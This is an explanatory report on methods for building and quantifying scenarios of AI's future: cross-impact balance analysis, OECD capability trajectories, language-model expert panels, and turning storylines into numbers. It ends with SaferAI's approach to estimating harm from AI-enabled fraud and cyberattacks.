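GO-Science states that its scenarios assume higher capability will generally bring higher adoption, because more reliable systems have more uses and earn more trust. It accepts that this could be wrong. Restricted access, legal obstacles or the habits of organisations could hold adoption down while capability rises, and fewer people might then lose their jobs. None of the five scenarios describes that future, since adoption is broad or fast in all three where progress continues or accelerates. An employment department that tested its plans against all five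 would therefore never consider a future in which AI is very capable but employers hardly use it. This is a bigger gap than the brief treatment of effects such as loneliness, which departments can add to an existing scenario.

A single adoption axis also averages over groups that may adopt AI at different speeds. For fraud, the most worrying combination might be criminals who take up AI quickly and banks that take it up slowly, which would look like moderate adoption in a national average.

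### Adding up influences

*Cross-impact balance analysis* uses degrees of influence instead of simply banning or allowing a pair. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle of the University of Stuttgart developed it in 2001 and published a full description in 2006. His *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (2009) explains the algorithm and its mathematics. ZIRIUS, the Stuttgart centre that maintains the method, says on its *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab* page that it suits subjects where people understand the individual connections in words but cannot follow the whole system in their heads.

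The analyst first lists the drivers and their possible states. For every pair of drivers, experts then judge how strongly each state of one promotes or hinders each state of the other, usually on a scale from −3 to +3. They judge each direction separately, for example the effect of rivalry on research and the effect of research on rivalry. According to the Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)*, the judgements can also come from published research or the analyst's own estimates.

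To test a combination, the analyst adds up the influences on each state:

score of a state = sum of the judgements on that state from the current states of all the other drivers

A combination is *consistent* if no driver has an alternative state with a higher score. Ties are allowed.

Here is an invented example with three drivers of AI's future. Each row is a source of influence and each column a target.

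| | Progress fast | Progress slow | Adoption wide | Adoption limited | Rivalry strong | Rivalry weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Progress fast** | – | – | +2 | −2 | +2 | −2 |
| **Progress slow** | – | – | −2 | +2 | −2 | +2 |
| **Adoption wide** | +1 | −1 | – | – | −1 | +1 |
| **Adoption limited** | −1 | +1 | – | – | +1 | −1 |
| **Rivalry strong** | +2 | −2 | −3 | +3 | – | – |
| **Rivalry weak** | −2 | +2 | +1 | −1 | – | – |

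The imaginary experts accept the UK assumption that fast progress encourages adoption (+2), and think it also intensifies rivalry between states (+2). Wide adoption funds research and gives countries a shared interest in stable trade. Strong rivalry speeds up research, but it also brings export controls and broken supply chains, which keep many people from using AI (−3).

One possible combination is fast progress, limited adoption and strong rivalry. Fast progress scores −1 from limited adoption and +2 from strong rivalry, for a total of +1, compared with −1 for slow progress. Limited adoption scores −2 + 3 = +1, and strong rivalry scores +2 + 1 = +3. The combination is consistent because each state scores higher than its alternative.

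If adoption is wide instead, fast progress scores +3 and strong rivalry +1, so both are still consistent with the other states. But wide adoption scores +2 − 3 = −1, against +1 for limited adoption. The combination is inconsistent because the experts' judgements imply that adoption would not stay wide. The only other consistent combination of the eight is slow progress, limited adoption and weak rivalry.

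These experts agreed with GO-Science that capability drives adoption, but still arrived at the future missing from the UK set. An assumption that is reasonable for two drivers can fail when a third is added. However, the result depends heavily on one rating. If the experts had rated the effect of strong rivalry on wide adoption at −1 instead of −3, and changed the opposite entry to match, wide adoption would have had the higher score. At −2, the scores tie and both versions pass. So people who agree on the direction of every influence can reach different futures if they disagree about the strength of one.

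The arithmetic is more useful in larger systems. Weimer-Jehle works through an example in which five people influence one another's opinions on a public question. Each can approve, disapprove or be indifferent, which gives 243 combinations. Only two of these are consistent. In both, two people who have no direct influence on each other share an opinion, because influence reaches them through others. Few people would find this pattern by reading a list of drivers.

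The analyst can check every combination for consistency, or start from one and repeatedly switch any failing drivers to their best-scoring states. Weimer-Jehle describes several rules for doing this, which all lead to the same consistent combinations but may reach them from different numbers of starting points. In the example above, changing every failing driver at once leaves four of the eight starting points alternating indefinitely between two inconsistent combinations. Changing only the first failing driver in table order each time leads four starting points to each of the two consistent combinations. Using the number of starting points that lead to a combination as a measure of its likelihood would therefore give a different answer under each rule.

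Consistency is also narrower than plausibility. A consistent combination is one that would remain stable if the judgements were right, but a system that is still changing may spend years in an inconsistent one. For example, fast progress, wide adoption and strong rivalry could easily coexist in 2030 if export controls took until 2035 to have their full effect. This is a serious reason to keep some inconsistent combinations when scenarios look only a few years ahead.

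### What the method found in older climate scenarios

Climate researchers have used cross-impact balance to check scenarios that others had written. In 2000 the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, published a widely used set of emissions scenarios built around four main storylines. One described a convergent world, and another a world of self-reliant regions with a growing population.

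Schweizer and Kriegler's *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios* (2012) scored these four storylines for consistency and compared them with the other possible combinations of the same assumptions. The storylines varied widely in consistency, and the comparison showed that the set underrepresented futures with highly carbon-intensive development.

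The second finding is probably more important, because critical readers are less likely to notice a missing storyline than an inconsistency in one they have been given. If a whole type of future is missing, every study that uses the set omits it too. The finding still depends on the judgements in the matrix, and other experts might have judged differently. It also doesn't show that the missing future was likely, only that the set underrepresented it given how consistent it was.

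A similar check of the UK scenarios would be feasible. It would require 750 judgements for six drivers with five positions each, or 270 with three positions each. The check could show whether the combination of high capability and low adoption is inconsistent with expert judgements or was never considered.

### Four trajectories for one driver

The OECD avoided much of the problem of combining drivers by building its scenarios around a single one, AI capability. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four paths for capability, which Bengio and colleagues also use in their safety report. It treats social and economic conditions as possible causes of faster or slower progress, not as separate axes.

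The OECD team reviewed published research, interviewed nine specialists in computer science and robotics, and asked a wider group of experts to comment on drafts. It described each path using nine indicators: language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, metacognition (monitoring one's own reasoning), knowledge and memory, vision, physical manipulation, and robotic intelligence. Each indicator runs from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human ability. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on every indicator.

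To make the paths more concrete, the team also extrapolated the length of tasks that AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take a person. For software tasks, this length had been doubling about every seven months.

| Trajectory | Assumption about the trend | What AI can do in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Task length stops at twice its 2025 level | Tasks that take people hours, with substantial human help |
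| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before | Well-defined tasks that take people hours or days |
| Progress continues | Doubling continues at the same rate | Many professional digital tasks that take people a month |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before | Most or all cognitive work at or above human level |

Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% figure relatively arbitrary and show how the timeline depends on it. If each doubling took 30% less time than the last, the capabilities in the accelerating path would arrive in 2027. With 3% they would arrive in 2034, and with no acceleration in 2037. An assumption that nobody can yet measure therefore moves the result by as much as ten years. The lower end of the range has already proved too low for software, since the stalling path allowed for four-hour tasks and GO-Science cites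 a figure of 12 hours for February 2026.

Even scenarios with one driver depend on assumptions about how its parts combine. In the OECD team's main paths, different abilities keep improving at roughly their current relative rates, so robotics stays behind language. The team handles this better than GO-Science handles adoption, because it also describes eight variants, most of which depart from that pattern. In one, AI works well in digital settings but makes little progress in the physical world. In another, it remains poor at forming lasting memories. A modeller who needs a high-capability future with a particular weakness can use one of these variants.

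None of the OECD's four paths for AI progress is a complete scenario for a risk model. If progress continues, for example, fraud could still rise or fall depending on how banks respond. The paths work best as one axis among several, much as GO-Science groups its five futures by how fast the technology advances.

### Should scenarios have probabilities?

Neither organisation says how likely its scenarios are. GO-Science says this is outside the scope of its report, and Hobbs and colleagues think the uncertainty is too great to judge. The experts they interviewed had little confidence in their own predictions.

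Leaving out probabilities has advantages for a stress test. An official who reads that Take-Off has a 5% chance may decide not to prepare for it, although a 5% chance of losing control over critical systems would justify a great deal of preparation. Assigning probabilities can also end useful discussion early, because a group that could agree that four futures are possible may never agree on percentages.

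Assigning probabilities to the scenarios is also technically difficult, because the probabilities add up to 100% only if the scenarios don't overlap and together cover every possible future. The UK scenarios meet neither condition, since the real future could contain elements of several or move from one to another. Each specific event in a scenario, such as the 2028 market correction in Slow Burn, also makes the whole scenario less likely, so each of the five, taken literally, has a probability close to zero.

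Even when scenarios come without probabilities, an official who divides a fixed budget between preparing for mass unemployment and preparing for cyberattacks still has to judge how likely each one is. Without published estimates, the official will use a private guess, and another department may use the opposite guess without either of them noticing. Nobody can calculate an expected loss without probabilities either, or check later how well the experts judged what was likely.

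The specialists who spoke to the OECD mostly expected capability levels in line with slowing or continuing progress, although all of them thought a wide range was possible. A reader who sees only four equally prominent boxes would also miss this judgement about likelihood.

The objection is stronger for risk assessment, where analysts usually want an estimate that may be too high but not too low. *Using Cross-Impact Analysis for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2022) argues that cross-impact methods without probabilities are problematic for this purpose. In the example above, the combination of fast progress, wide adoption and strong rivalry failed the consistency test, so an analyst would normally drop it. But if it had a 5% chance and would do ten times as much damage as any other combination, dropping it would leave out a large part of the risk.

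The paper develops an alternative that accepts several kinds of statement about probabilities and about how the drivers depend on one another. These statements can be useful even if experts don't supply a complete set of numbers. Suppose experts put the chance of fast progress at 40% and of strong rivalry at 50%, but cannot say how the two are related. The chance of both happening must then be between 0 and 40%. If they add that fast progress makes strong rivalry more likely, it must be above 20%. A cautious analyst would use 40%, knowing that better evidence about the connection could at most halve it.

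Much of the disagreement therefore comes from treating detailed stories for testing policies and risk estimates as the same thing. Adding a probability to such a story does little to help test a policy, and nobody knows enough to justify a specific percentage. A risk estimate does need probabilities, but experts can assign them to measurable outcomes instead of stories. For example, the OECD paths could be redefined as non-overlapping ranges of task length in 2030, and experts could give a range of probabilities for each.

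### Can simulated experts supply the judgements?

Cross-impact balance needs so many judgements that small projects often limit themselves to a few drivers. In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, Ross and Ross (2026) had a language model supply the judgements instead, and tried this on Germany's transition to cleaner energy up to 2050.

A single model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, played all five experts on a panel covering policy, technology, infrastructure and markets, society, and the international context. The instructions told the simulated experts to argue and not to agree too quickly, but required them to reach one agreed answer on every item. They settled on 15 drivers with three states each, which implies 1,890 judgements and more than 14 million combinations of states. Each judgement consisted of a score from −3 to +3 and a confidence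 level from 1 to 5.

Ross and Ross then ran the system 10,000 times in five-year steps. For each run they varied the judgements at random, making larger changes where the panel had reported less confidence, and added shocks to test whether the results held up. From the results, a second simulated panel, with ten characters such as "Industry" and "Civil Society", chose a path that leads to net-zero emissions with a limited role for hydrogen. That choice is weak evidence about Germany, because the panel was instructed to prefer paths reaching net zero by 2050.

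The exercise shows that a language model can complete the whole procedure and leave a record that others can examine. Ross and Ross kept transcripts of more than 250,000 words, whereas human workshops rarely document their disagreements so fully. They say the approach can produce a new set of scenarios in days instead of months. A team could also easily test whether the conclusions hold by adding a driver, replacing one of the experts or repeating the entire workshop, which few human panels would tolerate.

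Ross and Ross did not compare the judgements with a human panel's, so they have not shown that the judgements are good. The five characters are also not independent sources, because one model plays them all, and they draw on the same training and are likely to share its errors. When they agree, their answer is roughly what the model would have given alone, with more discussion. Ross and Ross mention that different models could play the different experts. This would help somewhat, though models trained on much the same text may still make the same mistakes.

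The random variation doesn't solve this problem. At the highest confidence level, the simulation typically moves a score by only about 0.2 before any shocks, whereas the future in the three-driver example changed when one judgement went from −3 to −1. If a model scored that judgement wrongly with high confidence, nearly every run would produce the wrong future. With 10,000 runs, the sampling error on a share near 50% is only about one percentage point either way, but that doesn't measure how well the simulation matches the world.

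People also bring knowledge to a workshop that is missing from written sources. A fraud investigator may know from last month's cases that scammers have stopped using a technique, and a bank manager may know that staff ignore a new check that is officially required. A simulated "Civil Society" can suggest objections that the organisers overlooked, but it cannot consent to a compromise on behalf of real people, so its agreement gives the result no public legitimacy.

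Researchers could test a simulated panel by giving it a problem for which human experts have already filled in a matrix, preferably an unpublished matrix that the model cannot have read. They could then compare the two sets of judgements entry by entry and check whether both lead to the same consistent futures. They would also need to compare several human panels with one another, because experts disagree, and a model should not have to match one human panel more closely than another human panel would. Until someone does this, a simulated panel is best used to draft the matrix and find the judgements on which the outcome depends, so that human experts can spend their limited time on those.

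## How does a written scenario become numbers that a model can use?

In Open Frontier, one of the UK government's scenarios for 2030, attackers generally outpace defenders. A bank's managers can plan around that description, but a model of fraud losses needs a figure for how many attempts succeed. Environmental researchers had the same problem in the 1990s. Their models could calculate how a given population and income would affect rivers, crops or the climate, but population and income depended on how society would develop, which people mostly described in words.

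In *Report describing methodology for scenario development at pan-European and pilot area scales*, van Vliet, Kok and colleagues (2007) were planning scenarios of Europe's fresh water up to 2050. They considered turning words into numbers the most difficult part of the process. A storyline might have tourism increasing "much", but a model of water demand needs a percentage. Storylines also mention social capital and happiness, for which there were no hard data.

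Storylines can cover culture, values and institutions, which López Muñoz (2025), in *Creating local storylines for climate mitigation and adaptation with policymakers across Europe*, calls intangible. They also explain why particular inputs belong together, such as slow economic growth and high birth rates. Researchers could have avoided the difficulty of turning words into numbers by just running their models with a few different growth rates, but they would have lost both of these benefits.

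### Story and simulation

The usual way to connect a written scenario to a model is the *story-and-simulation* approach, which Joseph Alcamo of the University of Kassel promoted. His *Scenarios as tools for international environmental assessments* (2001) gives an early description. *The best of both worlds* (Kosow, 2016), a doctoral thesis on combining stories with models, sets out Alcamo's ten steps. They involve a small scenario team that coordinates the work, a larger panel of experts and affected people, and the modellers.

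The scenario team proposes the goals and an outline. The panel revises these and drafts the storylines. The team then assigns numbers to the *driving forces*, the model's inputs, such as population or the number of tourists. The modellers use these numbers to calculate *indicators*, such as how often a region runs short of water. They report the results to the panel, which revises the storylines. The groups quantify, calculate and revise again until they have an acceptable draft. They then send it out for general review, revise it once more and publish it.

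A panel on a dry coast might write a scenario in which tourism grows substantially and farmers keep all their irrigation. The modellers find that the reservoirs would be empty by August in most years. The panel then has to cut back tourism or irrigation, or explain where the extra water comes from, perhaps from desalination plants that need a great deal of electricity. If it chooses desalination, the next draft will include an electricity demand that nobody had thought of, which the modellers can use as a new input.

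That is the ideal, but few projects follow it closely. Kosow reviewed 18 projects that combined stories with models and found that they took at least two years and sometimes five or more. Many ran short of time or money. The United Nations' fourth *Global Environment Outlook*, for example, planned to send results back and forth between storytellers and modellers but gave this up for lack of time. Without this exchange, the panel never sees what its story implies and can't tell the modellers whether they understood it.

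### Five storylines for climate research

The most widely used storylines of this kind are the *Shared Socioeconomic Pathways*, five accounts of how the world might develop during this century. *Scenarios* (2022), a chapter in a book on the IPCC edited by Kari De Pryck and Mike Hulme, describes their origin. The IPCC had commissioned its own emissions scenarios since its first assessment, but in 2006 it handed the work to the research community, which developed the pathways between 2010 and 2016.

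The five pathways are a turn towards sustainability, a continuation of past trends, rivalry between regions, deep inequality, and fast growth powered by fossil fuels. They all leave out climate change and climate policy so that researchers can add different policies to the same society and compare the results.

Specialists turned each storyline into numbers in stages. Demographers translated it into assumptions about births, deaths, migration and schooling, and used these to calculate each country's population. Others projected the share of people living in cities, and economists projected income. In the rivalry storyline, poor countries invest little in education, so birth rates stay high while cities and incomes grow slowly. The projected world population in 2100 is roughly 12.6 billion, with about 60% living in cities, compared with about 7 billion and more than 90% in the sustainable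 storyline.

These projections go into *integrated assessment models*, which combine the economy, energy, land use and climate in one set of equations. The models calculate the emissions each society would produce. To reach lower emissions from the same starting assumptions, modellers add policies, usually a price on carbon. Flood researchers and harvest researchers can therefore assume the same population and income, and their results can go into the same assessment. Researchers have begun trying to add AI to the pathways.

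### One storyline, many numbers

The same storyline can be turned into different sets of numbers. According to *Scenarios*, the four storylines that the IPCC published in 2000 led to 40 quantified scenarios from six models. For the newer pathways, three separate teams projected income, and several groups ran each storyline through their own models.

Some of the variation comes from the scenario's wording. IPCC (2007) gives the example of a "region", which one reader may take to be a group of countries, another a single country and a third a province. A world of self-reliant regions would have very different trade flows in each case. The rest comes from the models. If a storyline has energy use becoming more efficient, one team may enter a yearly percentage, while another has to choose the cost of each kind of heating and engine. Even with the same figures for population and income, two teams'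 emissions will differ if richer people keep buying more energy in one model and their demand levels off in the other.

Such disagreement is useful if people look at all the versions, because the spread shows how much the numbers depend on interpretation. In practice, people often pick one version. The IPCC published six scenarios in 1992 and advised using the full range, but researchers often used a single high-emissions scenario as their baseline.

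### Ten ways to translate

*Methods for translating narrative scenarios into quantitative assessments of land use change* (Mallampalli, Mavrommati and colleagues, 2016) compares ten methods to help planners choose one.

| Method | How words become numbers | A main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| System dynamics | Participants draw causes and feedback loops, and modellers add equations | The accuracy of the results is often hard to check |
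| Fuzzy cognitive maps | Participants draw links between drivers and give each link a strength | Results come in rounds of calculation, not years |
| Agent-based models | Modellers write rules for how each farmer or household decides | They are complex and need detailed data |
| Fuzzy sets | Participants state which numbers a word covers | They leave out feedback between drivers |
| Pairwise comparison | Experts compare a driver's strength across storylines, two at a time | The scale is the scenario builders' own choice |
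| Bayesian reasoning | Experts start from a reference case and judge how well each value fits the storyline | Participants need some grasp of probability |
| Bayesian networks | Participants draw causes and attach probabilities to the links | They cannot contain feedback loops |
| Role-playing games | Players act as landowners or officials, and modellers use their decisions as inputs | Building agreement and trust can take a long time |
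| Surveys and interviews | Experts or affected people state the values directly | Interviews take time and money |
| Literature review | Modellers adapt published projections to the storyline | Storytellers and modellers may not agree on the reading |

A panel can use system dynamics or a cognitive map to work out how the drivers influence one another, and fuzzy sets or a survey to supply values for a model whose structure is already settled. These are different tasks, so a project could sensibly use one method for each.

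Mallampalli and colleagues rate the ten methods on criteria such as cost and ease of use, but they call the ratings subjective. They based the ratings on published work and did not have all ten methods translate the same story. The comparison can therefore help a team rule out methods that it lacks the time or data for, but it cannot show which method gives numbers most faithful to the story. It is hard to see how anyone would measure faithfulness, except by asking the people who wrote the story.

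### What does "much" mean?

Fuzzy sets deal directly with vague words. A number can belong to a fuzzy set to any degree from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully), whereas it either belongs to an ordinary set or does not. Growth of 60% might be a perfect example of growing "much", 40% a doubtful one and 10% no example at all.

Suppose five members of the coastal panel each give the range of growth in overnight stays by 2050 that they would call "much". Their answers are 30–50%, 40–60%, 50–70%, 60–100% and 70–150%. The modeller uses these ranges to draw a *membership function*, a curve that gives every growth rate its degree of membership in "much". The simplest version is a triangle that starts at 0 at the lowest figure anyone gave (30%), rises to 1 at the median of the five midpoints (60%), and falls back to 0 at the highest figure (150%).

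The panel does the same for "somewhat", which might give a triangle from 5% to 50% with its peak at 20%. The two triangles overlap between 30% and 50%. Growth of 40% belongs to each word to a degree of one third, so the panel doesn't have to set an exact boundary between them.

Many models accept only a single value. To get one, the modeller can take the triangle's centre of gravity, the point at which it would balance if someone cut it out of card:

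value = (lowest + peak + highest) ÷ 3 = (30 + 60 + 150) ÷ 3 = 80%

The same calculation gives 25% for "somewhat". If the coast now has 10 million overnight stays a year and each uses 300 litres of water, "much" growth raises the number of stays to 18 million and the water needed from 3 million cubic metres to 5.4 million.

With so few people, one answer can change the result a lot. If the fifth member had said 70–90%, the triangle would have ended at 100% and the value would have been 63%, although the peak would not have moved. A modeller could use the peak instead, but would then miss that someone on the panel had much faster growth in mind.

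The finished values can be combined into a path over time. In one European climate project, specialists' answers put a "low increase" in food imports at 22% and a "high decrease" at 63%. The storyline had a low increase until the middle of the century and a high decrease by its end, so the model used imports 22% above the 2010 level in 2025 and 2055, and 63% below it in 2100.

The triangle describes what the panel means by "much", not how likely tourism is to grow that fast, so a degree of membership is not a probability. Some modellers convert the triangle into a probability distribution so that they can run a model many times with different values. This treats disagreement about a word as uncertainty about the future, even though a panel could agree on what "much" means and still be wrong about how much tourism will grow.

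### Could anyone repeat the translation?

Kosow reports that Alcamo himself saw a problem with reproducibility. Storyline writers rarely state all their assumptions, so an outsider cannot reconstruct their reasoning, and another panel with the same brief might write a different storyline. He also called the conversion into numbers "one of the weakest links" of the approach.

Kosow gives an example from a project she worked on about Lima's water supply up to 2040. The project used cross-impact balance to build its storylines, so the reasoning behind them was unusually well documented. One driver was whether the price of water would cover the supplier's costs. Specialists first translated prices that covered costs into growth of 6% a year after inflation, and prices that did not into 3%. After two workshops and further discussion, they changed the figures to 3% and 1%, so the number that had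 represented prices too low to cover costs now represented prices that covered them.

The specialists had reasons for both versions, including past prices and official plans for new infrastructure, but nobody could have predicted the figures from the storyline alone. The choice also made a large difference. Under the final rates, the price rises from 2.20 soles per cubic metre in 2011 to about 3 soles in 2040 if prices do not cover costs, and to about 5 if they do.

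Fuzzy sets solve part of this problem, because anyone who has the panel's ranges can repeat the calculation and see which answers influenced it most. But five other people would give different ranges. Abandoning stories and using only models wouldn't help either. Kosow cites research which found that even openly available models rest on hundreds of built-in assumptions, many of them poorly documented. Keeping a careful record of who chose each number and why is a more realistic aim than finding a translation that every team would reproduce.

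### When the model has no variable for it

One of Kosow's interviewees said that in a typical first meeting between storytellers and modellers, the modellers are fine with population and economics but answer "Go away!" when somebody mentions governance. In global projects, the written part tends to become less prominent as the work goes on, because most of the people in charge are modellers and reviewers are more comfortable with numbers.

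Sometimes a variable in the model keeps the name of an idea from the scenario but no longer measures it. Local organisations in the Lima project wanted its scenarios to cover poverty and inequality, and proposed measuring low incomes and unmet basic needs, but the model needed data on how much water different groups use. The modellers therefore chose the five socio-economic levels that the water company already used to group its customers. The local organisations objected to the company's assumption that people at different levels need different amounts of water. Kosow notes that the label "poverty" had become misleading, since the model contained only the distribution of people across the five levels.

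This also limits the consistency check, which is supposed to be a main benefit of simulation. A water model can show that farms and hotels together would empty the reservoirs, but not whether the panel's assumptions about corruption and public investment contradict each other. Fuzzy sets don't help either, because, as Mallampalli and colleagues point out, they work only for things people can quantify and miss "softer" drivers such as cultural identity.

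One response is to choose or build the model after the panel has written the story. The Stockholm Environment Institute notes that the story-and-simulation approach seems designed for projects that already have a model, which is usual for global studies but less so for local ones. The institute instead develops a model to fit the indicators the story requires, though it accepts that this will always be partly an art. This adds cost, and if a model is made to fit one story, its results may be less likely to contradict that story.

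Another response is to link the written scenario and the model more loosely. In two Swiss projects on local energy supply, researchers developed a vision of the future and a set of numerical calculations separately, gave them equal weight, and connected them in words. One vision can then have several numerical versions and include things the model leaves out. Loose linking probably suits subjects whose most important drivers are social, but it makes contradictions easier to overlook because nobody has to enter the vision into the model.

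### A few models and many futures

The dependence on models matters more when there are few of them. The IPCC's fifth assessment drew on about 30 integrated assessment models, mostly from Europe, the United States and Japan. *Scenarios* describes a small, close-knit community of modelers, many of whose leading members have also been IPCC authors. Critics worry that governments come to see only the futures these models can represent as possible.

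Their main example is technology for removing carbon dioxide from the air. It does not exist at the necessary scale, but it appears in so many of the scenarios that meet international climate goals that it can seem unavoidable. Critics trace this to the models' assumptions about technical progress, their search for the cheapest solution, and the lower weight they give to future costs. The models represent new technology better than changes in how people live, and they include almost no futures without economic growth. A government that looks only at their results will therefore see many more options for building technology than for reducing energy demand.

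The pressure can also affect a single number. At a workshop in Central Asia, participants using fuzzy sets gave figures for economic growth that were too extreme for the modellers' software. They preferred their own figures to the modellers' alternatives, and the modellers then used the highest growth that the software could handle. The participants' figures may well have been unrealistic, but the software's limit determined the value used.

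Modellers reply that many of these limits are not permanent, and they are working on some of them. They have also published more of their documentation and code, which has helped critics find questionable assumptions. But publishing these does not by itself add futures that the models leave out, and neither does building more models if most of them look for the lowest-cost solution. When many models share an assumption, they should count as closer to one piece of evidence for it than to many.

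Models of different kinds are more helpful. *Linking a storyline with multiple models* (Trutnevyte, Barton and colleagues, 2014) compared a detailed story about Britain's electricity supply up to 2050 with results from six models of the power system. The paper concluded that the story was too optimistic about savings in demand and about wave and tidal power. The story also underestimated how hard it would be to match supply with demand at every moment, and how much back-up capacity this would require. Writers have good reason to change a story on a physical point such as the need for back-up capacity. The models are a weaker guide to savings in demand, which depend partly on habits that a power model may represent poorly.

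Trutnevyte and colleagues therefore recommend going back and forth between story and models, as Alcamo did. Experience with fuzzy sets in Europe supports them. Participants' values changed strongly between rounds, and it took at least two rounds, preferably three, to bring stories and models into line, so the common practice of stopping after one is hard to defend. But repetition can only correct things that appear in both the story and the model. Roman, Kwakkel and colleagues (2025), in *A “Scope, Simulation and Story” approach to identify future spatial development scenarios*, object to the usual order, in which models only evaluate scenarios people have already written. They propose running the simulation before writing the story. This could turn up futures that a panel would not have imagined, though it gives the model even more influence over which futures people discuss.

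### Translating distrust of AI

A storyline about AI might include the sentence "adoption is limited by public distrust". In this example, all the figures are invented. Without distrust, AI would do 30% of the work it is suited to in 2027, 60% in 2030 and 80% from 2033 onwards. A modeller using the method could represent distrust in at least three ways.

| What distrust changes | 2030 | 2033 | 2036 |
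|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no distrust) | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| Sets a ceiling of 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Delays adoption by three years | 30% | 60% | 80% |
| Makes people refuse AI for half of the work it would otherwise do | 30% | 40% | 40% |

All three translations fit the sentence and give the same result for 2030, but by 2036 they range from 30% to 80%. A fuzzy set would not help the modeller choose between them, because if the panel said that "limited" means between 20% and 40%, all three would still fit in 2030. Somebody has to pick the parameter before the panel can attach numbers to it, and here that choice affects the result more than any reasonable disagreement about what "limited" means.

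Each version also leaves out the reason for the distrust. Better checks by banks might restore trust lost to voice-cloning scams, but they would make little difference to people who distrust AI because of job losses. Public distrust would not stop criminals from using AI, and it could make fraud worse by leading people to ignore genuine warnings from their bank. Because all three versions turn distrust into lower use, none can represent the UK scenario "AI Disrupts the Workforce", in which people distrust AI but still use it widely.

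A modeller could recover some of this by giving trust its own variable and separating criminals from everyone else. The modeller would then need to know how strongly trust affects use, and whether using AI makes people trust it more or less. The panel's sentence covers neither, so the modeller would have to ask the panel.

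## How does case and expert evidence become an estimate of harm?

A model of harm needs estimates of facts such as how many criminal groups will use AI next year and how often their attacks will succeed. Discussion can't settle these facts, although it could settle what the panel meant when it wrote "adoption is limited by public distrust". These estimates come from records where they exist and from specialists where they don't, and the model also needs a way to combine the estimates.

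Jackson and colleagues compare two leading proposals for turning such evidence into estimates of harm from AI. The more detailed one comes from SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out six steps that lead from choosing scenarios to estimating harm. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the steps to cyberattacks.

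### Four numbers multiplied together

The method extends the earlier fraud calculation by splitting the number of attempts into two factors:

expected yearly harm = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

Suppose 100 criminal groups each make 10 attempts a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $50,000. That gives 1,000 attempts, 20 successes and $1 million of harm a year. Now suppose AI raises every factor by 50%, so that 150 groups make 15 attempts each, 3% succeed, and each success costs $75,000. None of the four changes would look alarming alone, but they multiply, and the harm rises to about $5.1 million a year. Errors multiply in the same way, so if experts overestimated each factor by 50%, the estimate of harm would be about five times the true figure.

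SaferAI separates the number of actors from the number of attempts because AI can increase attacks by attracting new criminals or by letting existing ones work faster, and these may require different remedies.

### Where each kind of evidence enters

| Step | What the modellers do | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose scenarios | Combine types of attacker, target and attack, and keep the most important combinations | Past incidents, specialists' advice |
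| 2. Build a model of each | Break the scenario into the four factors and the steps an attacker must complete | Catalogues of attackers' methods, specialists' advice |
| 3. Estimate the baseline | Give every factor a value for a world without AI | Incident statistics, case studies |
| 4. Choose indicators | Pick a measurable sign of AI ability for each factor | Benchmark scores |
| 5. Estimate the uplift | Judge each factor's value at several levels of AI ability | Expert judgement |
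| 6. Combine the estimates | Calculate a range for the total harm | None that is new |

The classifications that SaferAI used allow 560 combinations of attacker, target and attack. The team took advice from four cybersecurity specialists and reduced these to nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. It favoured attacks that were common in the past, dropped unrealistic combinations, and kept only scenarios in which it expected AI to make a noticeable difference.

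For the baseline, the team collected figures from government agencies, police, security companies and the specialist press, and generalised from case studies. Many of the figures covered the previous two or three years. Their age, usually a weakness, helped here because few attackers were using AI at the time. Selective reporting is a bigger problem. Attackers who publish anything mostly publish their successes, and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations, so the record lacks the failed attempts needed to calculate a success rate.

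A specialist reviewed each baseline. To test whether such reviews catch errors, Murray and colleagues gave one reviewer twelve probabilities with reasons for each, having deliberately falsified three of the probabilities and their reasons. The reviewer objected to all three. This suggests that the reviewer was attentive, but it doesn't show that the other nine figures were right. The team also acknowledges that people who start from a finished estimate tend to stay close to it.

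In the fourth step, the modellers choose *key risk indicators*, measurable signs they use to infer a parameter's value. They considered more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks and kept two. Cybench has 40 puzzles of the kind used in hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. Trials that compare people working with and without AI would be more informative, but they are expensive and apply only to the AI system tested. Reports of incidents involving AI were too scarce to use. Historical evidence therefore shapes the scenarios and the baseline, while the estimate of what AI adds depends on test scores and how experts interpret them.

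### Asking the experts

No data connect a benchmark score to a criminal's chance of success, so modellers ask experts to estimate the relationship. They name a benchmark task and ask the expert to imagine an AI system for which this is the hardest task it can reliably solve, meaning more than nine times out of ten. The expert then estimates how likely an attacker with that system is to complete a given step of an attack. The expert does this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. The modellers join the estimates into a curve and use it to read off a probability for any benchmark score, including scores that no AI system has yet reached.

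SaferAI collects the answers with the *IDEA protocol*, which stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. It is a form of *Delphi study*, in which experts give estimates in several rounds and can revise them after seeing the others' reasons. Each expert first makes estimates alone. The group then discusses them, and in SaferAI's version experienced forecasters lead the discussion. Afterwards each expert privately gives a second set of estimates, and only this set is used in the model.

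For each value, the expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible figures, and a percentage confidence that the true value lies between them. An expert might estimate the damage from one attack at $50,000, with a range of $30,000 to $120,000 and 80% confidence in that range. People asked for a range at a fixed confidence level often make it too narrow. Letting them choose the range first and then state their confidence in it is meant to reduce this overconfidence.

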